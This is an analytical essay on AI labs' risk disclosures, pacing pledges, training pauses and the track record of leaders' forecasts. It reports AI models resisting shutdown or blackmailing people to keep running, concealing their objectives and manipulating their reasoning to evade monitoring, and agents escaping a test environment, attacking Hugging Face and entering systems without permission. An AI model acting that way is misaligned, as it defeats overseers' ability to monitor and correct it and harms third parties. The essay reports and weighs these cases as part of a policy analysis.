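Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks. SpaceX's filing devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, Boston 25 News reported. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and counted 69,800 words in that section, against 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words. Few people expect quantum computers to threaten humanity, so the length of a risk section mostly reflects lawyers' tendency to write at length about unfamiliar technology.

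The content is more unusual. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company shared this concern. It warned that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. It also warned that a flaw in one model could pass to later models it had helped build, where the flaw would be "difficult to detect or remediate". According to Nolan, Anthropic also said that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

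The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

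The two readings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the journalists compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz compared the S-1 with the danger as he and many people at Anthropic see it. Investors cannot tell from the word "could" that Amodei himself estimates that danger at 10% to 25%. The passive wording of the main warning also supports Mowshowitz. It describes the danger as arising particularly if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy. It leaves out who might misuse the systems or allow them to operate this way, so an investor could forget that Anthropic is one of the companies deciding how much autonomy AI gets.

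His objection to the businesslike tone is weaker. Anthropic wrote that AI progress might outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and added that this could adversely affect its business. Securities law requires companies to disclose what might harm the investment, so any company would have to phrase the risk in roughly that way, even though it sounds absurdly mild next to human extinction. The phrasing is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's attitude.

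Anthropic did not treat every problem in its S-1 as routine. It disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. It also disclosed that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". This second disclosure may owe more to the law than to the company's candour. A company that cared only about its share price would have preferred not to tell customers and investors that it might be losing the ability to check its own product, but Anthropic had already published research on deceptive behaviour in its models, and leaving the problem out of the filing would have been legally dangerous.

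Mowshowitz's other two findings are more useful for judging the call to slow down. He found that Anthropic committed in the S-1 to embedded evaluators but made the rest of its pacing plan conditional on the whole industry, as Amodei had in his September essay. He also found that the business plan centred on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals. Amodei had written in the essay that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

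Someone can consistently believe that nobody should do something and that their own company must do it as long as everybody else does. But the S-1 is a better guide to Anthropic's behaviour than the essay, because it describes what the company intends to do under current conditions, while the essay describes the world Amodei would like.

Anthropic's spending commitments also suggest that it did not expect to slow down alone for a year. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Mowshowitz, put its cloud computing agreements, most of which can't be cancelled, at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI unit, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered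 all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about 55% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The contracts don't rule out a slowdown, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers rather than to train better models. But it would have to keep revenue growing to pay for them, and that would be hard if its models fell behind.

If Anthropic's founders decide against slowing down, they cannot blame shareholders. They jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the investors who bought stock in November cannot outvote them on those matters.

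### What Anthropic did after the share sale

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of progress. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thought companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build AI safely.

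Amodei also announced a restriction that Anthropic would adopt without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. He had recommended that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* pointed out.

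In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. He now thought 85 km/h would have been fairer.

Some arithmetic supports him. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, two weeks of research with no AI at all would set Anthropic back about one week. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could still use the previous model. If future models speed up research much more, the delay could approach 14 days per model, but not exceed it. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement took off,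 in which case six waits would delay progress by 12 weeks at most. Amodei thought the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one he volunteered. Six waits of that length could delay progress by as much as 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he had said would make a real difference.

Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic also has a reason to start small, since a long wait that OpenAI didn't match would mainly help OpenAI.

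Anthropic's other measures were a bigger sacrifice. It delayed the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the pre-training delay, and that it had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were, and a company that feared theft of its models would want to fix them anyway. The delay goes further than what Mowshowitz had found in the S-1, which described pacing as something for the whole industry to do.

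A company in Anthropic's position that was interested only in promotion would also have published both essays and, at its lawyers' insistence, a long risk section. It might well have adopted the 14-day wait, which attracts press coverage and loses the company perhaps a week. But it probably wouldn't have held back finished models or delayed the next one unless an accident had forced it to. Investors don't seem to have considered the delay a great sacrifice, though. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but the rise may have had other causes.

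The embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices, and METR's finding about the speed of progress has already given Anthropic's critics a number to use. But Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". AI companies were letting evaluators in without showing them everything an employee would see, since even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect. A company concerned about its image would also want evaluators to see only part of its work. The promise's value as evidence therefore depends on how much access METR gets.

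Amodei claimed in the second essay that Anthropic had given up revenue "at many points" for the sake of its mission. The clearest example concerns how others use its models rather than the pace of development. In February 2026, the month in which Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic risked a great deal by refusing, which makes it more believable when it says it will accept losses for its principles, but this is only indirect evidence that it would fall behind OpenAI for the sake of safety.

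### Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's research

OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar argument in *An Alien Mind*, dated 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety bars, and said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

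On the same day, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Pachocki wrote in his essay that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that he didn't think greatly accelerating this research was the right collective choice. OpenAI had passed up a chance to improve its models at mathematics because he felt that automating research, including alignment research, was more urgent.

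Amodei and Pachocki describe the same dilemma. Each thinks self-improving AI is dangerous, and each helps lead a company that is building it because the other company is. Continued work on automated research doesn't show whether a leader's warnings are sincere or promotional, since either kind of leader would continue. Acts that would help the companies stop together, such as letting outsiders verify what each is doing, are better evidence.

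Pachocki admitted that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main method for catching bad behaviour, which is to read the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and the newest can do more without writing out any steps.

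Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, when a company interested only in publicity would have had every reason to hide its warning. But some of the news was already getting out. *An Alien Mind*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called the essay an excellent warning and said that Pachocki had rushed to head off misunderstandings after a leak about changes to the design of OpenAI's models. The essay is also partly promotional. Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and his example of a model that reasons its way around its values came from another company.

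### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused some of its work before the essay appeared, and it stopped more two weeks afterwards.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What had gone wrong | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Restarted the large run on 28 August and began rolling out Astra on 3 September |
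| Late September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had reached a public chatbot, and others had entered government websites without permission | Cited the pause in November as proof of its commitment |
| Late September 2026 | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done worse in safety tests | Kept GPT-6 Astra available |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a slowdown in both the development and release of new models. But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra that month mostly shifted computing power to other models.

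The September pause was broader. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that an agent working on a search task had found a gap in the limits on its internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI later said that the pause had done it real competitive harm. By late October Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, after a quarter in which Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI. The pause may explain why OpenAI had no model to match Opus 5.5, though not why Opus 5.5 was so good. However, Mowshowitz was already waiting for Astra 6.2, and shelving 6.1 does OpenAI much less harm if a better model soon replaces it.

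A shortage of chips could also explain slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by training fewer models, since it can sell the computing power instead. The shortage may therefore have made the September pause easier to accept. It explains August less well, because most of the computing power freed then went to training other models.

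The incidents also make OpenAI's pauses less informative about its intentions than Anthropic's delay. To illustrate with invented figures, a sincerely cautious company might pause after a public accident with probability 0.95 and a promotional one with probability 0.7, since both would face angry officials and nervous customers. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Without an accident, the cautious company might delay a model with probability 0.4 and the promotional one with probability 0.1, for a ratio of 4. However, OpenAI seems to have given up more in September than Anthropic did in November. A promotional company that paused after the accidents would probably have paused only the affected training run and resumed as soon as the headlines faded. The length of OpenAI's pause therefore matters a great deal, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek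 Verdi* reported on 1 December that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

### The yardstick OpenAI proposed

In November OpenAI proposed a way for companies to slow down together. In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki suggested using measurements such as perplexity to decide when developers should stop and prove that a model is safe. Eight days later, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, which developers could relax as safety techniques improved. They also said that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

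Perplexity is a better choice than it first appears because it measures how far pre-training has come. Pachocki said in September that monitoring had declined partly because better pre-training lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. A falling perplexity figure may therefore show roughly when a model can start to think in ways that its monitors can't read. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on this ability.

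The measure would miss other dangers. Pachocki accepts that it doesn't fully capture what models gain from reasoning step by step, which they learn in large part through reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not have covered the reinforcement learning that OpenAI itself paused in August. Pachocki also conceded that comparisons between companies would be difficult.

In November, Altman and Brockman didn't say who would enforce the limits, and unlike Amodei they gave governments no role. In September, Pachocki had suggested outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A company that called for caution to promote itself would prefer the November version, which sounds as strict as Pachocki's but binds nobody. It might also have published the perplexity figures, since they show customers and investors how far OpenAI's models have improved. It would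 have been more reluctant to promise to publish them regularly, because rivals can learn from the figures and people would notice if it later missed an update.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Keeping this promise requires no sacrifice now, but it will become harder as the loss on OpenAI's code approaches 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next big change in abilities. OpenAI could then hold back the model until its evaluators agreed that they could monitor it, or it could proceed without their agreement. If it stopped publishing the figures before that point, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it had proceeded.

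## How lab leaders' past forecasts turned out

Lab leaders have been making forecasts for years, and many of the deadlines have passed. A leader whose earlier forecasts came true would deserve more trust, but nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how accurate these leaders are. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed a series of their statements about AGI, but the aim was to explain how such promises attract investment rather than to score them. Anyone who wants a track record has to assemble one from transcripts, blog posts and news reports.

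The table below compares nine forecasts by four current lab leaders with what happened. Each has a date and fairly precise wording, and eight have come due. In the ninth, made in 2011, Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Famous forecasts tend to be bold ones that failed, so the table also includes some that did better and attracted less attention. The forecasts aren't a random sample, and four come from one interview, so the table can't show how often lab leaders' forecasts are right in general.

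That interview is the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from March 2025. The forecast about agents is from a blog post by Altman. Morris (2024) reported the later of Musk's two forecasts in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. The earlier one is from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions and attributes this one to an interview in *The New York Times*.

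| Speaker and date | Wording | Source | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years" | His blog | End of 2019 | Nearly true, about three years late | Some: by 2019 separate systems had most of the skills |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Written interview | 2028 for the 50% | Open | A lot: he called "human level" a vague term |
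| Amodei and colleagues, 2019 | In five years, models would earn "billions of dollars of revenue" and help people code | Council on Foreign Relations | 2024 | True | Little, but the wording is Amodei's recollection in 2025 |
| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | Boys Who Cried AI | 2025 | False | Little |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Morris | End of 2025 | False | Little |
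| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | Altman | End of 2025 | True of some software teams, doubtful elsewhere | Almost unlimited |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Council on Foreign Relations | September 2025 | False for all code, probably false for Anthropic's | A lot: whose code, and what counts |
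| Amodei, March 2025 | "in twelve months, we may be" at "essentially all of the code" | Council on Foreign Relations | March 2026 | True of some engineers, not of Anthropic as a whole | A lot, because of "may" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "We may actually hit that this year", about models that could help unskilled people make biological weapons | Council on Foreign Relations | End of 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out in May 2025 | A lot: Anthropic judged its own model |

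### A date that moved and a date that stayed

Musk's forecasts are the clearest failures. In the April 2024 interview, he also said that AI smarter than the smartest human was coming "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024). By that wording, his deadline was April 2026 rather than the end of 2025. But in January 2026 he was still saying that such AI might arrive by the end of the year, so he evidently didn't think it had come in 2025, and few people would argue that it came by April.

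In April 2024 Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that it would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk had simply moved the date back by two years. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each forecast and got no reply. The two forecasts aren't quite the same, because doing everything digital at a superhuman level is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person. Still, Musk's date was about 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it came only about five months closer in more than two years.

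Axios argued in early 2025 that "a few years" is a convenient AGI forecast because it is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that most will forget the promise. Musk has tended to give shorter timelines, which makes his missed forecasts easier to notice. In December 2025 he told staff that xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026, and Gizmodo (2025) pointed out that he had said "Next year" in May 2024.

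Legg has barely changed his date. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from before his 2011 forecast, he wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his average was 2028, because he thought AGI could come much later than 2025 but not much earlier. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

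His recent forecast keeps the date but is more specific about the technology. He now gives a 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements like new scientific theories, three to six years later. His forecast has slipped by several years if "human level" in 2011 meant full AGI, but hasn't changed if it meant minimal AGI. To pass his proposed test, a system would have to complete all the typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weakness.

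His forecast of a "proto-AGI" was easier to check. He described a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could describe images, hold a simple conversation and control a robot arm. It arrived three years late and still didn't quite match Legg's description, because it couldn't process sound. But Legg was closer than most AI researchers in 2011, who would have found the idea of one such system within a decade far-fetched.

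### Forecasts that partly came true

Altman's forecast about agents could hardly turn out false, because he said only what "may" happen. If he had said "will", its accuracy would depend on which companies he meant. By the end of 2025, coding agents were changing how AI companies worked. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months. The tool had also spread well beyond Anthropic. The company's study of how people use Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This is evidence that agents had joined the workforce, but it is of little help in judging whether most companies were producing more. Zuckerberg's disappointment with agents in July 2026 suggests that Meta, a very large company, had expected more from them than it got.

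Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that language models would be earning billions of dollars within five years. They were right, although models in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph. But he chose which old predictions to mention, and may have forgotten others that failed.

His forecast about biological weapons also did fairly well. He said that during 2025 models might reach AI Safety Level 3, the level at which a model could help an unskilled person do work that would otherwise need a PhD in virology. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Level 3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Anthropic hadn't shown that the model was that dangerous, so the release is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it.

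In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is impressive for a ten-year forecast but far too wide for one about the next three to six months, like his forecast about code.

### Was AI writing 90% of the code?

Answering a question about jobs in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (by September 2025), and that in twelve months (by March 2026) "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how its parts fit together and whether the design was secure.

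He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast failed badly. Just over six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that people put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures were similarly low. In January 2026, Fortune reported that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most companies other than Anthropic. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) gave a figure of about 30% for Microsoft and cited a study in *Science* that found AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

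Ryan Greenblatt assessed Amodei's forecast in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic's own code. Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied, "on many teams", and added that it wasn't uniform.

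Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was probably false even for Anthropic. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half the lines Anthropic merged into code that other employees might use or that might go into products. Some teams had reached 90%, but he thought they were a minority. He thought AI's share of all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

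Both figures could be right. If Anthropic merged 100 lines of code, half of them written by AI, and AI also wrote 400 lines of throwaway scripts, then AI would have written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code (450 of 500 lines). Greenblatt thought most people would understand "the code" to mean roughly what engineers merge. That seems right, because Amodei was discussing programmers' jobs, and few companies pay programmers mainly for scripts they throw away.

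Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic put the company-wide share of code written by AI at 70% to 90%, Nolan reported. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code, according to Anthropic. The company said its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. It called the 80% conservative because its system missed some of Claude's work and the remaining lines included code that conventional software had generated. If this software-generated code made up a ninth of the total, Claude's 80% would be 90% of the rest. On that count, the forecast may have come true by May 2026, about eight months late.

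In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, with engineers approving the results (Pichai, 2026). He put the share at 50% the previous autumn, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* noted that it had been 25% in October 2024. The share was rising quickly, as Amodei had predicted, but it was well short of 90% when his deadline passed, so his forecast was much too early.

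Amodei had said that AI might come to write "essentially all of the code." By March 2026 it was writing 80% of the code at Anthropic, so the forecast had not come true there unless 80% counts as "essentially all." It had come true for Cherny and some other engineers.

### Why the share of code says little about productivity

Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive. AI makes it easy to produce code that is barely worth having, which raises AI's share of the code without adding much useful work. Early surveys were consistent with this view. Redwood Research noted that in late 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, although Claude was probably already writing most of the code they merged.

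One reader found the guess surprisingly low, arguing that good companies check code before merging it, so if AI wrote 90% of the merged code and quality hadn't collapsed, engineers should be at least four times as productive. But good code doesn't always matter much. Anthropic says its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and tidy up old code, which they wouldn't otherwise have done. Many of them also thought that Claude's code was still worse than what people at the company wrote in late 2025, and only reached about the same quality in 2026.

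Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up a fraction s of the working week, and AI reduces that time to nothing, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/(1 − s)

If writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's time, automating all of it makes the engineer only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. This limit is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. At Anthropic, as AI produced more code, people's ability to review it became a new bottleneck.

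Companies' own estimates of the gain are larger. Anthropic's fourfold figure for Mythos Preview was the median guess of 130 research staff in March 2026, though the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Pichai wrote that AI agents and engineers had completed one complex rewrite of old code six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. He chose this example to impress Google's cloud customers, so the average gain is probably much smaller.

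### Scoring a forecast

If a leader gives a probability, observers can score the forecast even when the leader was unsure. The most common method is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. Applied to the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, with the 50% that Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic and his own 6%, the scores would be:

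| Forecast | If powerful AI arrives in time | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so the comparison depends on Greenblatt's score. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, he will have the better score, but that won't prove that 6% was a good estimate. If the true chance was 20%, more than three times his figure, he would still score better four times out of five, and his average score would be about 0.18, compared with Anthropic's 0.25. His forecast has the better average score whenever the true chance is below 28%, the midpoint between the two estimates.

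Many forecasts together could show much more clearly than one whose probabilities are more accurate. Suppose Anthropic gave each of ten unrelated events a 50% chance and Greenblatt gave each a 6% chance. If none of them happened, that outcome would be about 550 times as probable on Greenblatt's figures as on Anthropic's, compared with about twice as probable for a single event. But lab leaders' forecasts are related, because nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly for two years, ten forecasts may fail for the same reason, and an observer will have learned little more than from one.

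Leaders' forecasts are hard to score mainly because they rarely include probabilities. Amodei gave one at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years. If that means a 75% chance by March 2029, his Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. He gave no probability for his forecast that AI would write 90% of the code. Greenblatt supposed that Amodei's wording implied about a 65% chance within six months, but another reader could reasonably choose 55% or 90%, which would score 0.30 or 0.81 if the forecast is judged wrong.

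### Leaders compared with expert panels

Outsiders, by contrast, have underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in past forecasting contests). Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading by 2025. The experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI went on to achieve, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, whereas the median expert had predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035.

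FRI wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Yet in a survey that April and May, the median date for AGI was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

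The leaders' dates are about two decades earlier than FRI's. Altman said AGI would "probably" arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029 (VentureBeat, 2025). Different definitions explain part of the gap. FRI requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Altman has used the term much more loosely. But Amodei's standard of a Nobel Prize winner is also very high, and his date was no later than 2029.

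FRI's experts could be right about 2050 even though they have repeatedly underestimated AI's results on tests. AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a gold medal in mathematics doesn't mean a system can run a hospital ward. Still, given their record, the experts should probably move their dates earlier, though nobody knows by how much. Greenblatt's record is similar on a smaller scale. He was right to doubt the forecast about code in 2025, but AI then improved faster than he expected in 2026.

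Lab leaders have tended to expect AI's real-world effects sooner than they came, while outsiders have tended to expect its test results later than they came. A reader who wants a date for AGI could reasonably choose one between the two groups' forecasts, but these records cover different kinds of question, so neither shows how much to adjust a forecast for AGI.

### How quotation distorts the record

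Most people know these forecasts from headlines and lists, which often change them. A January 2025 VentureBeat article quoted Altman's "may see" correctly, but its subheading said agents "will join the workforce this year". After Amodei's interview, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast about "all the code produced" and captioned his photograph with the claim that AI would be writing all code in a year, although he had said "may". In January 2026 another Fortune article gave his deadline for AI writing 90% of code as six to nine months, three months longer than he had said. The first two changes make the speakers look more reckless, and the third makes Amodei look more accurate.

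A quotation that leaves out a speaker's hedges can also make a forecast look wrong too early. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human "might" arrive by the end of the year, then added, "I would say no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026) quoted him as saying, "By the end of 2026, AI will surpass human intelligence." If no such AI has arrived by 1 January 2027, anyone relying on Mint's version will judge Musk wrong, although the deadline he gave was the end of 2027.

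Boys Who Cried AI misrepresents Legg's forecast more seriously. It lists 2018 as his predicted date for human-level AI and marks the prediction incorrect, but he had given that year a 10% chance. The quotation on the website doesn't appear in the interview it cites. On the Brier scale, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, his 10% forecast scores 0.01, whereas a firm prediction of 2018 would have scored 1.

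A website that lists only failed forecasts would mislead even if every quotation were accurate, because a leader who was right 90 times out of 100 would appear there only for the ten misses. Leaders who recall their best predictions create the opposite bias. A fair study would start with a fixed set of interviews, record every forecast in them along with its hedges, and agree on how to judge each one before checking what happened.

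## Whether forecasts and warnings serve the speaker's interests

A complete record of a leader's forecasts would show how often they came true, but not why the leader made them. The industry's critics often say that leaders talk this way because it benefits their companies. Investors like companies that seem close to AGI, ambitious engineers want to work at them, and governments consult chief executives who warn of disaster. If leaders would say the same things whether or not they were true, a reader can learn very little about AI from their statements.

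### The argument from interest

At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, Andrew Ng, founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI and co-founder of Coursera, gave three reasons for businesses to "hype up AI fears" (NDTV Profit, 2026). First, he said, fear is good publicity, because people talk about claims that AI will end the world or take their jobs. Second, it impresses investors, who may conclude that a product capable of wiping out humanity must be very powerful. Third, a company that has spent billions of dollars training models doesn't want competitors to give similar ones away, and frightened regulators might stop those competitors.

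Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, add a fourth motive, escaping blame. In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (the Turkish edition of "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", which *MIT Technology Review* published in September 2026), they argue that talk of rogue or superhuman models shifts responsibility from companies to products. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they write, journalists and legislators discussed the software as if it had acted alone, when prosecutors should have been pursuing OpenAI. Ng likewise warns that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". Gebru and Bender also think that fear of imaginary machines distracts people from existing harms, such as higher electricity bills and asthma among people who live near data centres.

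The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls AGI central to AI companies' "sales pitch for investment". It says that keeping AGI always on the horizon has a "market-preserving function", because investors then continue to pay for chips and data centres. It thinks warnings about human extinction have much the same effect as promises. Bender made a similar point in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). In her view, people who say AI will kill everyone and people who say it will solve every problem are both telling customers that all-powerful machines are inevitable and nearly here, and that they should buy them soon.

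Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

1. Leaders gain investors, recruits or favourable rules when people think AI is close or dangerous.
2. People tend to say what benefits them.
3. Leaders would therefore probably say that AI is close or dangerous even if it weren't.
4. Their statements are therefore weak evidence.

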